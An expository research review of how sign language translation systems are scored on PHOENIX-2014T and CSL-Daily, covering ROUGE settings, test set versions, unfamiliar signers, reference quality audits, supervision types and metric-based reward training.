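Other developers have reused the value in newer software. The audio captioning library aac-metrics still defaults to 1.2 (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l*), although users can now see and change it. PaddleNLP's *rouge* has the same default under the name gamma.

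Vedantam's code also departs from Lin's definition when an item has several references. Lin scores the output against each reference and takes the best result, whereas Vedantam's code takes the best precision and the best recall separately. Suppose one long reference contains all five words of an output in order, which gives perfect precision, and a second reference consists of just two of those words in order, which gives perfect recall. The code combines the two and gives the output a score of 100, although it matches neither reference exactly. PHOENIX-2014T has one reference per item, so of the two differences only β affects its scores.

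### ROUGE in sign language code

Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list nlg-eval as the program used for GFSLT-VLP's BLEU. Grusky's search rules group nlg-eval with the captioning package, so if GFSLT-VLP's ROUGE also came from nlg-eval, it has a β of 1.2. The rebuilt systems' ROUGE scores have the same β, since Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues scored all of those systems with nlg-eval. For Sign2GPT they list SacreBLEU, which doesn't compute ROUGE, so Sign2GPT's ROUGE must come from another program.

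It isn't easy to check how ROUGE was computed in the older codebases. The instructions accompanying the code for *Neural Sign Language Translation* (Camgoz, Hadfield and colleagues, 2018) and *Sign Language Transformers* (Camgoz, Koller and colleagues, 2020) don't name a ROUGE package or its settings. A reviewer has to open the scoring functions, and even an import line may not be enough to identify the package. The summarisation script *cal_rouge.py*, for instance, imports two ROUGE packages.

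Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) rescored four systems on PHOENIX-2014T in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*. They printed a ROUGE signature that specifies ROUGE-L, one reference, stemming on and version 0.1.2. That version number matches Google's rouge-score package, which doesn't use the captioning package's β. Their score of 43.2 for SpaMo therefore isn't enough to conclude that it beats GFSLT-VLP, whose published score is 42.49.

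#### A gap of four points

GFSLT-VLP's published ROUGE score is 42.49, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues got 46.87 when they rebuilt the system. That is 4.38 points higher, while BLEU-4 rose by only 0.53. A difference in β can't explain the ROUGE increase, because going from F1 to β = 1.2 would add that much only if the outputs were about three times as long as the references.

The added full stop might. If output and reference are equally long, a matching stop at the end of both raises ROUGE-L by (1 − F)/(m + 1), with F on a scale from 0 to 1. At 12.2 words per sentence and a score of 42.49, that is about 4.4 points, against roughly half a point for BLEU-4. The effect is larger for ROUGE-L because the stop always extends the common subsequence by one word, whereas in BLEU-4 it reliably helps only the single-word precision. (A package that discards punctuation would show no change.)

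This evidence is circumstantial. The numbers are consistent with the published score being computed without the stop and the rebuilt system's score with it, but the rebuilt system also came from new training runs and may simply have produced better wording. The original output file would settle the question.

Whatever the cause of the gap, SignCL's published ROUGE lead shrinks from 6.55 points to 2.17 when compared against the rebuilt baseline. When Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues added SignCL's training term to that baseline, ROUGE rose by 0.43 points.

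### Newer tools and reporting

ROUGE still has no widely adopted counterpart to SacreBLEU. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *SacreROUGE*, released a library that includes both the one implementation that passed all of Grusky's tests and a faulty one with the same name. Many researchers use Hugging Face's software for evaluation, and its ROUGE metric runs Google's package. Grusky found that this package's default ROUGE-L differed from the original on 97% of summaries, but that its setting for multi-sentence texts always matched with stemming off. The two settings should agree on single sentences.

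Reporting was still poor in the year Grusky's paper appeared. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) surveyed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that 62.6% of those using ROUGE gave no implementation details. A printed signature like the one from Yazdani and colleagues is still a good sign, but like a BLEU signature, it wouldn't show whether a full stop had been added.

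### When two ROUGE scores are comparable

A reviewer can compare two ROUGE scores if both teams used the same variant, β, package, version and stemming setting, and split the text into words and punctuated it in the same way. For longer texts, the sentence splits must match too. Scores computed with one script in a single paper usually meet these conditions, even if the script uses a β of 1.2. With non-English text, a reviewer may also want to check that the package handles umlauts or Chinese characters properly, because Grusky's tests don't cover them.

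For copied scores in the forties on PHOENIX-2014T, the choice of β changes ROUGE by less than half a point if outputs are within 10% of the reference length, but a full stop can change it by about four points. A full stop could therefore account for all of FLa-LLM's 2.78-point lead over GFSLT-VLP and most of Sign2GPT's lead of about 6.4 points, so those differences are unverified. C²RL's lead of 8.47 points is too large for a full stop alone to explain.

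## Checking the test set and its reference translations

Two BLEU-4 scores with the same signature are comparable only if both teams scored the same sentences against the same references. The benchmark's name doesn't guarantee that. For example, WMT's 2014 English–German test set has one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004. Post explains that the organisers found problems in the data during the evaluation and removed about a tenth of it. They later corrected the problems and released the full set. Many researchers didn't know there were two versions and reported a score without saying which they had used. SacreBLEU calls the shorter version `wmt14` and the longer one `wmt14/full`.

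Removing problem sentences from a test set can raise scores. Czehmann and colleagues used the official references to score four systems on all 642 PHOENIX-2014T test items, then on only the 462 that a human signer could translate with confidence. Every system scored higher on the smaller set, by 2.1 to 3.6 points.

A paper's description of its data can also be wrong. The text of *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* gives the standard PHOENIX-2014T split as 7,022 training, 269 development and 966 test videos. Those numbers are for one of the paper's own experimental splits, and its results table has the correct ones. Counting the lines in the reference file is safer. The PHOENIX-2014T test file should have 642, of which 630 are distinct, according to Ranum and colleagues.

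### Testing on unfamiliar signers

In the standard split, the same nine interpreters appear in the training, development and test sets. A system may therefore do well partly because it has learned how these nine people sign. Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* by dividing all 8,257 videos by signer and running nine rounds, or folds. Each fold used one signer for testing, a second for development and the other seven for training. They retrained three gloss-free systems this way with the original settings: GFSLT-VLP, SignCL and the older GASLT.

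For unfamiliar signers, their abstract gives BLEU-4 scores of 3.59 for GFSLT-VLP, 8.26 for GASLT and 3.66 for SignCL, all far below the published scores. These scores come from three different folds, so each system was translating a different person. They place GASLT above GFSLT-VLP, the reverse of the published order, but on the signer for whom GASLT scored 8.26, GFSLT-VLP scored 9.19.

| System | Published score, standard split | Figure in the abstract | Mean of nine folds | Lowest and highest fold |
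|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 3.59 (Signer08) | 10.53 | 3.59, 17.30 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 8.26 (Signer07) | 10.24 | 7.94, 13.38 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 3.66 (Signer05) | 4.18 | 2.58, 5.43 |

On unfamiliar signers, GFSLT-VLP's lead over GASLT shrinks from 5.70 points to an average of 0.29, and GASLT scores higher in four of the nine folds. The plain average gives a fold with 47 test videos as much weight as one with 2,191. If the folds are weighted by their number of test videos, GASLT leads by about 9.5 to 9.4, so the two systems are best described as tied. SignCL falls from first place to last.

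It is harder to say how much of the drop the unfamiliar signers caused. The scores for the standard split match the published ones to the second decimal, so Artiaga and colleagues presumably copied them instead of retraining the systems on that split as a check. Some of the new training runs may have gone wrong. In the fold that tested Signer01, SignCL translated nearly every video as a variation of one sentence, the introduction to a forecast for Saturday the 29th of November. GFSLT-VLP often produced a similar sentence in its worst fold. A system might do this because it fails on new signers, or because it never learned to use the video. Scoring the same trained copies on videos of the familiar signers that were not used in training would have distinguished the two explanations.

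GASLT's results are better evidence that unfamiliar signers matter, since it lost about a third of its score without repeating one sentence as its output. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop either, because GASLT scored only 13.38 on a fold with 7,893 training videos, more than the standard split has.

### Sentences that occur in the training set

The same experiment on CSL-Daily had the opposite effect on SignCL. Several people signed each sentence in that dataset, so removing one signer leaves other people's recordings of the same sentences in the training set. Between 93% and 100% of the distinct test sentences in each of the ten folds also occurred in training. SignCL averaged 52.60 BLEU-4 over the four folds that Artiaga and colleagues completed, more than three times its published 16.16 on the standard split. GASLT averaged 3.63 over all ten folds, slightly below its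 4.07 on the standard split.

SignCL had probably memorised many of the sentences and only had to identify which one was being signed. GASLT could have benefited in the same way but on average did not, although it reproduced a few repeated sentences word for word.

Exact repetition is much rarer on PHOENIX-2014T. In *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation*, Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues (2026) attribute it to splitting the corpus by forecast segment, which can put the same sentence in both the training and test sets. Ranum and colleagues found 31 test references that occur word for word in the training set. Six systems averaged 52.5 BLEU-4 on these sentences and 21.4 on the rest. But the repeated sentences average only 5.8 words and together contain about 2% of the test set's words, so they can't add much to a corpus score.

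Near-copies of training sentences matter more. Ranum and colleagues scored the tenth of the test set that least resembled any training sentence, and BLEU-4 was about an eighth of its value on the full set. Some of those sentences may be difficult for other reasons, but a system that scores 22 overall may be close to useless on a forecast with unusual wording.

### What the references contain

The official references transcribe the presenter's speech, so they may differ from what the interpreter signed. To measure the difference, Czehmann and colleagues recruited a deaf signer fluent in German Sign Language as a second language.

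The signer first compared glosses with German sentences for 307 of the 7,096 training pairs, sampled in short blocks from the whole training set.

| Finding | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No difference, or only minor ones | 165 | 53.7% |
| Glosses lack information that the German contains | 97 | 31.6% |
| Wrong word or number | 33 | 10.7% |
| German lacks information that the glosses contain | 13 | 4.2% |

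Some errors were serious, such as "seven" for "minus seven" or "February" for "August". However, the comparison was between glosses and text, and a gloss records only part of the signing. German Sign Language has signs for February and August that differ only in mouth movement, so a gloss can be wrong where the video is clear. Gloss-free systems don't use the glosses, so these percentages are weak evidence about their training data.

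In the second part of the audit, the signer translated all 642 test videos into German without seeing the glosses or the official German. This took 55 hours. The signer was confident about 462 of the translations. Some of the other videos cut off a sign at the beginning or end, or had text covering the interpreter's face or hands. In others, the signer couldn't tell which place the interpreter meant.

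Czehmann and colleagues then scored the fluent human's translations against the official references. The full set scored 11.8 BLEU, and the 462 confident translations scored 14.8. All four automatic systems scored higher on the same 462 videos, between 17.33 and 30.26.

The systems had trained on 7,096 of the presenters' sentences and had learned how presenters phrase a forecast, while the signer was describing what the interpreter signed. A faithful translation loses points wherever the interpreter left something out or the signer chose different words from the presenter's. The scores therefore don't show that the systems understand signing better than the signer does.

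Formatting may also explain part of the gap. For the system comparison, Czehmann and colleagues lowercased all text, spelled out numbers and added full stops, but they don't mention these steps for the human score. German capitalises every noun and the official references are lowercase, so unprocessed translations would lose many matches. The translations are public, so anyone can rescore them.

The audit's main limitation is that one person did it. Czehmann and colleagues write that using several native signers would have strengthened the design. With a single translator, we can't separate faults in the references from that person's misunderstandings or habits of phrasing.

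Separate evidence shows that people can score low on this kind of task. In *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation*, Tanzer, Shengelia and colleagues (2024) gave fluent deaf signers the same task as a machine, using clips from How2Sign, a dataset of instructional videos in American Sign Language. The signers scored 19.8 BLEU when they saw each clip alone and 21.5 when they also had the surrounding context. Their scores on isolated clips ranged from 5.2 for one interpreter in the videos to 39.5 for another, and were higher for interpreters who followed English more closely.

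For a third of the clips, the signers needed context to understand key parts. A signer may assign a person or thing to a point in space and later refer to it by pointing there, and someone who sees only the later clip can't tell what the pointing means. The audit suggests that Tanzer and colleagues were wrong to guess that a human test on PHOENIX-2014T would be "uneventful". They guessed this because the subject is narrow and the interpreters aren't native signers.

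### Four systems under new references

Czehmann and colleagues next used the 462 confident human translations as references for the four systems. TwoStream-SLT is the only one that learned from glosses, and it uses body keypoints as well as video. SEM-SLT learned from numerical representations of whole sentences. SpaMo passes features of the signer's appearance and movement to a large language model. Signformer is a small model meant for devices with little computing power.

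| System | Official references, 642 items | Official references, 462 items | Human translations, 462 items | Both references, 462 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 | 30.26 | 13.39 | 34.89 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 | 27.27 | 8.89 | 31.01 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 | 24.87 | 10.59 | 27.91 |
| Signformer | 14.8 | 17.33 | 6.72 | 19.60 |

The two columns that score 462 items against a single reference give the cleanest comparison, because only the references differ. Every score falls by more than half. SEM-SLT goes from 2.40 points ahead of SpaMo to 1.70 behind, while the first and last places stay the same. The confidence intervals of these two middle systems overlap, so the reversal could be due to chance.

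SEM-SLT leads again when outputs can match either reference. This doesn't settle which system is better, because most of the matches still come from the official references, which share far more word sequences with the systems' outputs than the human translations do.

Czehmann and colleagues also used BLEURT, a metric in which a trained language model estimates how close two texts are in meaning. SpaMo scores higher than SEM-SLT on BLEURT with either set of references, and BLEURT scores fall much less than BLEU scores when the references change. TwoStream-SLT's BLEURT score, for example, drops from 0.626 to 0.587. The systems' output is apparently closer in meaning to the human translations than the BLEU scores suggest.

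### Two studies of the metrics

Yazdani and colleagues kept the official references and had GPT-4o-mini reword the output of the same four systems without changing its meaning. BLEU fell by more than half for every system, from 28.2 to 12.7 for TwoStream-SLT and from 22.2 to 9.3 for SpaMo. BLEURT rose slightly. So a system that conveyed the weather correctly but worded it differently from the reference would lose most of its BLEU score.

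Yazdani and colleagues also asked four language models to grade the original translations from 0 to 100. The average grades were 75.5 for TwoStream-SLT, 69.9 for SpaMo, 62.9 for SEM-SLT and 58.8 for Signformer. BLEURT ranks the systems in the same order, but BLEU, ROUGE and a metric based on runs of characters all put SEM-SLT ahead of SpaMo. The grades are a reason to doubt the BLEU ranking, but they don't establish the correct one, because the study collected no human judgements and the language models tended to rate text higher when another language model had reworded it.

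The four outputs are comparable because Yazdani and colleagues generated them all and scored them with the same settings. They used trained copies where available and retrained the other systems. For Signformer, they had to choose the video features because its paper didn't specify how its developers had extracted theirs. The scores are therefore for these copies and may differ somewhat from the original systems' scores. The audit shares some authors with this paper and lists identical scores for the full test set, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence about SEM-SLT and SpaMo.

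Ranum and colleagues rescored six other systems. Four of them, GFSLT-VLP, SignCL, FLa-LLM and C²RL, are from the running example. The other two are CiCo, whose method comes from research on matching sign videos with text, and SingleStream, a version of TwoStream that uses only video and still learns from glosses. For the five gloss-free systems, Ranum and colleagues used copies that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues had trained in their common codebase. For SingleStream, they used its developers' release. They generated and scored all the translations with one program, so differences in scoring can't explain the results. The comparison is weaker evidence about the original gloss-free systems, because they didn't use those systems' weights. C²RL, for example, scored 21.2 in this comparison, against a published 26.75.

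All six systems scored between 21.1 and 23.6 BLEU-4. Ranum and colleagues covered parts of the picture to see how much of these scores depends on the signing. With both hands covered, GFSLT-VLP, SignCL and CiCo kept at least 80% of their scores. With hands and face covered, the five gloss-free systems still averaged 7.3 BLEU-4 points, almost three times the gap between the best and worst of the six.

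Ranum and colleagues go too far in describing those 7.3 points as what a system scores without reading any of the signing. Their masks followed the outline of the hands, so a mask's shape could reveal the hand's shape. Rectangular masks lowered the scores further, by roughly 10% of the original score. A signer's mouth also carries information, so a good system should be able to translate something with the hands hidden. When Ranum and colleagues replaced the visual information with random noise, no system scored above 1.2.

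Their analysis of individual words is more convincing. About 37% of BLEU-4 came from function words such as articles and prepositions, which a language model can often guess from the rest of the sentence. The German test references contain 1,155 prepositions and similar words, compared with 57 in the glosses.

As an alternative, they had a language model write multiple-choice questions about each reference and then try to answer them using only a system's translation. SingleStream and CiCo have almost the same BLEU-4 score (23.5 and 23.6), but the model could answer 65.5% of the questions from SingleStream's translations and only 56.2% from CiCo's. For the other four systems, it could answer between 52.6% and 55.0%.

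The method handles rewording better than BLEU. In a test on text from seven languages, it was also better at telling paraphrases from similar sentences with a different meaning. But the questions still come from the official references. If the presenter mentioned thunder and the interpreter left it out, a perfect translation of the video would fail the question about thunder. Ranum and colleagues also didn't have signers rate the translations against the videos, so the evidence that their scores track human judgement comes from translation between written languages.

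### What the faults do to each claim

Two systems' scores can be compared only if both were computed on the same test sentences and reference translations, even if those references are poor. SEM-SLT's output scores 23.7 against the official PHOENIX-2014T references, and SpaMo's scores 22.2. Those scores would still be correct if half the references described something nobody signed, because they measure only how well the output matches the references. If one team had used different sentences, the scores would not be comparable, however good the sentences were.

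The claim that SEM-SLT is the better translator also requires that the references describe what the interpreters signed and that the metric give credit for correct translations in other words. The audit casts doubt on the first condition, and the rewording experiment contradicts the second. SignCL's score of 52.60 on the CSL-Daily folds may be accurate, but it is not evidence that SignCL can translate a sentence it hasn't seen.

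Authors can make a claim about their system safer by narrowing it. If they claim only that it translates these nine interpreters, they don't need to test it on a tenth. But narrowing the claim doesn't help when information is missing from the video, because any translator could only guess it.

### Whether every system suffers equally

The comparison between systems is still partly fair because they all face the same flawed test set. When a reference has the wrong month, every system loses a few matches, and errors like that should mostly cancel out. Large differences also remained after the audit, with TwoStream-SLT first and Signformer last whichever references Czehmann and colleagues used.

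The reply fails when a fault raises scores for something that one system does more than another. Switching from official references to human translations lowered TwoStream-SLT's BLEU score by 56% and SEM-SLT's by 67%, which was enough to change the order in the middle of the table. Repeated sentences in CSL-Daily more than tripled SignCL's score but did not raise GASLT's. The results on unfamiliar signers support the same conclusion, although the doubts about the training runs make them weaker evidence.

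The human score is an even bigger problem for the reply. A system that reported exactly what the interpreters signed, but in its own words, might score about as low as the human signer did. It would then rank below Signformer despite being an excellent translator. A shared test set can't make that comparison fair, because the fault mostly penalises the better system.

Changing the references moved SEM-SLT by 4.10 points relative to SpaMo, while Sign2GPT, SignCL and FLa-LLM lead GFSLT-VLP by only 1.08 to 1.65 points in published scores. Another pair of systems may move by a different amount, but leads this small need a direct check. Authors who still have their system's output can score it and the baseline's output against the 462 human translations without retraining. If their system still leads, they have some evidence that the lead doesn't depend on imitating the presenter. If the baseline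 leads instead, they can still report their higher score on the official references, but they shouldn't present it as better translation.

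## Comparing systems with different inputs and supervision

Two systems tested on the same videos and scored against the same references may still differ in their inputs and training. One may be trained only on the 7,096 PHOENIX-2014T training videos and their sentences. Another may also be trained on human glosses, take body positions from a separate program as input, and generate its German with a language model trained on web text.

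For each system, a reviewer can list what it received in training and what it receives at test time, since the two often differ. TwoStream, for instance, used glosses in training but needs only video to translate.

The test-time list comes first because an input used at test time can reveal part of the answer. *Sign Language Translation with Sentence Embedding Supervision* (Hamidullah, van Genabith and España-Bonet, 2024) describes the system referred to earlier as SEM-SLT. It learns from sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. To see how well the text half of the system could do, the researchers gave it the embeddings of the reference sentences, and it scored 38.0 BLEU. The complete system scored 24.2 from video.

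The input behind the 38.0 was computed from the answer, so the 38.0 isn't a translation score. Hamidullah and colleagues compare it with 28.39, which they list as the best result for turning human glosses into German, and suggest that an embedding represents a sentence better than glosses do. The comparison can't support this, because the embedding encodes the presenter's own sentence, while glosses describe what the interpreter signed. The 28.39 is also probably from the wrong row. In the TwoStream paper's results table, the same earlier system scores 27.61 on the development set and 28.39 on the test set when it translates video, the same two numbers that Hamidullah and colleagues list for glosses.

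### Video, keypoints and precomputed features

Raw video contains everything the camera recorded, including the interpreter's clothes and the background. The system has to work out from a few thousand examples which parts matter. Chen, Zuo and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stream Network for Sign Language Recognition and Translation*, argue that this redundancy leads an encoder to miss handshapes and movements, and that video-based systems get much worse when the signer or background changes. (This is a different Chen from the one behind FLa-LLM and C²RL.)

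Body keypoints are the positions of joints and facial landmarks in each frame. A separate program, the keypoint estimator, finds them. TwoStream uses 79 keypoints: 42 on the hands, 26 on the face and 11 on the upper body. Keypoints leave out clothing and background, but also much of the fine detail of hands and faces. They are least reliable when a hand moves fast enough to blur.

The estimator computes keypoints from the video, so they can't contain anything that wasn't in it. But they do bring in outside knowledge, because the estimator learned from a large set of images with labelled body positions. A system that uses keypoints therefore benefits from human labels, even if nobody labelled any signs.

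Some teams run a pretrained image or video model over the frames once, store the features and train only on those. This saves a lot of computing, but the translation model can't recover details that the features leave out. If the pretrained model had learned to recognise glosses, a system built on its features would also benefit from gloss supervision, even if it never loaded a gloss file. Hamidullah and colleagues state that their frame features contain no gloss information, and a reviewer should look for a similar statement in any gloss-free paper that uses precomputed features.

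#### What the TwoStream ablation found

TwoStream processes video and keypoints in two parallel networks that exchange information. The results below come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. They are for recognition, which means writing down the glosses, on the PHOENIX-2014T test set. Scores are word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and extra glosses as a percentage of the glosses in the reference, so lower is better.

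| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Video only | 22.42 |
| Keypoints only | 27.19 |
| Both, with the final predictions averaged | 21.55 |
| Both, with connections between the two networks | 20.12 |
| Full model | 19.32 |

Keypoints alone produce more errors than video alone, but adding them to video reduces error. Averaging the video and keypoint predictions lowers error by 0.87 points, and letting the two networks exchange information lowers it by another 1.43. The remaining 0.80 comes from three additions to the network and its training that don't change the input, so not all of the 3.10-point improvement should be attributed to keypoints.

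For translation, the gain is smaller. A video-only version scored 28.16 BLEU-4 and the full model 28.95. The full model also combines three translation networks, which could raise the score by itself, so Chen and colleagues tested the two-stream encoder with just one translation network, attached to its video side. That version scored 28.68. Three copies of that network, trained with different seeds and averaged, scored 28.70. So most of the 0.79-point gain seems to come from the two-stream encoder, but the individual differences approach the ordinary variation between training runs.

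In the translation ablation, a version labelled with a K scored 27.98. Its keypoint network still receives information from the video network, so this is not a keypoint-only score, despite the label. The paper has no keypoint-only translation score.

"Uses keypoints" is too vague for a reviewer's record, because a keypoint system that includes the mouth has quite different inputs from one that doesn't. With upper-body points alone, the recognition error was 48.46. Adding the hands reduced it to 36.88, then adding ten mouth points reduced it to 28.20, and adding the rest of the face reduced it to 27.19.

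In *RVLF*, Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also tested a combination, but their gloss-free system starts from 77 keypoints and adds image features from crops of the hands and face. A pretrained image model, DINOv2, extracts these features. On CSL-Daily, before a final training stage described below, keypoints alone scored 22.93 BLEU-4. Adding the hand crops gave 23.27, the face crops 23.69, and both 24.31. In both papers, the combination scores about a point higher than its parts, which is about the size of many published gains.

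### Glosses and their substitutes

Human glosses are the most expensive supervision, and TwoStream uses them at several stages of training. Its video and keypoint networks are trained with them, and its translation network is trained on pairs of glosses and German sentences before it receives any video features. If TwoStream predicts glosses at test time and translates those instead of the video features, its score falls from 28.95 to 26.71, presumably because the glosses lose information that the features keep.

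It is hard to say how much gloss supervision improves scores. In the question-answering test by Ranum and colleagues, the gloss-supervised SingleStream led the best gloss-free system by 9.3 percentage points on PHOENIX-2014T and by 20.4 on CSL-Daily. It also led in BLEU-4 on CSL-Daily, with 28.2 against 16.9 for the next system. But SingleStream was the only gloss-supervised system in the comparison, and it also has a different video encoder and comes from a different codebase, so these differences may account for part of its lead.

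Pseudo-glosses, such as the content words that Sign2GPT learns to detect, can substitute for manual glosses without anyone having to label the signing. They come from the German sentence, so they may include words for things the interpreter left out, and they don't show the order of the signs.

#### Sentence embeddings in place of glosses

SEM-SLT uses sentence embeddings in place of glosses. A pretrained text model turns each German sentence into an embedding, and the video part of the system learns to produce that embedding from the signing. To compare embeddings with glosses, Hamidullah and colleagues used the code from *Sign Language Transformers* to train three versions: one with no extra supervision, one with glosses, and one with embeddings.

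With either glosses or embeddings as supervision, the system reached 20 BLEU on the development set and ended at about the same quality. The version without extra supervision lagged behind. Training with embeddings finished after about 5,000 steps, compared with 12,000 for glosses. The settings came from the original gloss-based system, so if they favoured either kind of supervision, it was probably glosses.

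This experiment is much better evidence about supervision than two scores from different papers, but it is still limited. The paper shows only development-set curves, one per version, and no test scores. Embeddings appear to have replaced glosses without a visible loss in one small model. They also replaced human work on each video with knowledge from outside text, so the method uses extra supervision even though it needs no extra annotation.

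The full SEM-SLT system used more pretraining. The table gives its test scores with two text generators, the pretrained mBART and a small transformer that the researchers first trained on Wikipedia. In every version, they had already trained the video part to predict embeddings, and the columns show whether they kept the embedding target during the final joint training.

| Text generator | Embedding target dropped | Embedding target kept |
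|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 13.4 | 18.8 |
| mBART | 17.3 | 24.2 |

Keeping the embedding target added 5.4 or 6.9 points, and switching to mBART added 3.9 or 5.4. SEM-SLT leads GFSLT-VLP's published score by 2.8 points, which is smaller than any of these gains. A reader who saw only the two published scores could not tell whether the lead came from the embeddings or the language model.

A follow-up paper, *SONAR-SLT* (Hamidullah, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025), took its targets from SONAR, a much larger embedding model trained on text and speech in many languages. Its system scored lower than SEM-SLT on BLEU (22.01 against 24.10) but higher on BLEURT (0.545 against 0.481). The paper attributes the lower BLEU to its model not being fine-tuned on sign language text. This fits the rewording experiments' findings on BLEU and the presenters' phrasing, but the two systems differ in too many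 ways to be sure.

The follow-up also measured the effect of pretraining its visual component on embeddings. The system scored 22.01 on PHOENIX-2014T when the pretrained component was trained further, 21.56 when it was frozen, and 19.79 without pretraining.

### Extra sign language data

Extra signing video can affect scores more than anything else on the list. In Rao and colleagues' results table for How2Sign, the benchmark of American instructional videos, two pairs of rows each show one system with and without pretraining on YouTube-ASL, which is about ten times as large.

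| System | How2Sign only | With YouTube-ASL |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube-ASL baseline | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| SSVP-SLT | 7.0 | 15.5 |

Without the extra data, the first system can barely translate. But extra data doesn't always help. A SEM-SLT model trained on both PHOENIX-2014T and How2Sign scored 24.1 on the German test set, compared with 24.2 for training on the German data alone. How2Sign uses a different sign language and covers different subjects, so there may have been little to transfer.

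These variants are easy to confuse when copying scores. The SONAR-SLT paper lists SEM-SLT's 24.10 under "monolingual", but the BLEURT score beside it, 0.481, belongs to the version trained on both languages. The mistake makes no difference in this case, but a similar one on How2Sign could change a score by ten points.

### Whether "gloss-free" is a fair class

Papers usually rank gloss-free systems separately. This is useful because most sign language datasets have no glosses and won't get any soon, so a team with such a dataset wants to know which system works without them. It doesn't matter to that team if one system uses a bigger language model than another, as long as both models are free to download.

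The gloss-free label is much less convincing as a class for comparing methods, because it rules out gloss annotations but permits almost every other kind of help. The gloss-free table in the SONAR-SLT paper includes GFSLT-VLP, which learns by matching videos with sentences; Sign2GPT, which uses pseudo-glosses; SignLLM, which turns video into a sequence of discrete codes and prompts a frozen large language model with them; and SEM-SLT. SONAR-SLT uses an image model, a video model, an embedding model that covers 200 languages, and machine translations of the German sentences into English, French and Spanish. Its visual component was also trained on CSL-Daily, which provided extra data from a different sign language.

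Outside models also keep improving, so part of the rise in published scores may come from better language modelling. A gloss-free system from 2025 can generate German with a stronger language model than a system from 2023 could. RVLF, for example, uses Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Rao and colleagues suggest that its small gain on PHOENIX-2014T may partly reflect how little German was in Qwen3's training data.

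The RVLF paper's tables print in grey the systems that were pretrained on large external sign language collections. On CSL-Daily, Uni-Sign, one of the grey systems, scored 26.36, while RVLF scored 26.71 without such collections and with much less sign language data. The tables don't mark which systems use outside language models, keypoint estimators or image models, and this omission favours RVLF. A fairer table would keep the gloss-free block and add a column for outside models and data.

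### Training on the metric

Translation systems normally learn to predict each word of the reference from the words before it. This has two drawbacks, which *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) describes for image captioning systems. First, the system continues from correct words in training, but in use it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. Second, predicting the next word well isn't the same as scoring well on the metric.

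Reinforcement learning offers a way to train on the metric itself. The system writes a complete output, a program scores it against the reference, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An early and influential version comes from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. For each picture, the system writes one caption by sampling words at random according to its own probabilities, and another by always choosing the most likely word, as it would at test time. If $w^s$ is the sampled caption, $\hat{w}$ the most-likely-word caption and $r$ the metric, the gradient of the training loss is approximately

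$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

If the sampled caption scores 0.55 and the system's current best attempt scores 0.40, the difference of 0.15 makes the sampled caption more likely. If the sampled caption scores 0.30 instead, training makes it less likely. The method is called self-critical because it scores the system against its own output.

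Rennie and colleagues trained the same model on four metrics. CIDEr is a captioning metric that gives more weight to informative word sequences, and METEOR is based on matching words.

| Score | Trained on next words | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | **106.3** | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | **33.2** | 31.6 | 25.3 |
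| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | **55.4** | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | **25.9** |

On each metric, the model trained on that metric scores highest. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three metrics, which suggests that the captions themselves improved. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three metrics below the starting model's scores, so a reader who saw only METEOR would have seen an improvement.

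The captioning paper's tables list models trained on next-word prediction and metric-trained models under separate headings, with the same network designs in each. The weakest design scored 106.3 CIDEr after metric training, while the best design without it scored 101.3, so a single ranked list would have made the weakest design look better than the strongest.

#### The reward in RVLF

RVLF brings this kind of training to sign language translation, with a newer algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training video, the system writes eight translations. Each one receives a reward that is half BLEU-4 and half ROUGE-L:

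$$r_i = 0.5\,\text{BLEU-4}_i + 0.5\,\text{ROUGE-L}_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The value $A_i$ measures how far a translation's reward is above or below the average of its group. With four translations instead of eight, rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 would give values of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the last translation more likely and the first one less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

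RVLF trains on the two metrics that its paper then uses to rank it. On PHOENIX-2014T, it scored 26.83 BLEU-4 before the reward stage and 27.86 after it. The paper reports a gain of 1.11 points over C²RL's copied score of 26.75, and 1.03 of those points came from the reward stage. On CSL-Daily, RVLF already led C²RL by 2.70 points before the reward stage, which added another 2.40.

Rao and colleagues tested different rewards on CSL-Daily only:

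| Reward | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| None | 24.31 |
| ROUGE-L only | 25.66 |
| BLEU-4 only | 26.23 |
| Both | 26.71 |

The ROUGE-only row is the most informative. BLEU-4 rose by 1.35 points even though it wasn't the reward, so the system did more than exploit quirks of the BLEU formula. Still, both metrics count words shared with the same references, and a system can raise both by copying the references' phrasing more closely. Rao and colleagues conclude that the reward improves semantic consistency, but they didn't test this with a metric outside the reward, such as BLEURT, or with human judges. A reviewer should ask for such a test first, given what training on METEOR did to the other captioning scores.

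BLEU-4 is unstable on very short sentences, so Rao and colleagues add punctuation to the end of them. They describe this as a detail of the reward stage, and a small question a reviewer should ask is whether they also did it when scoring the test set.

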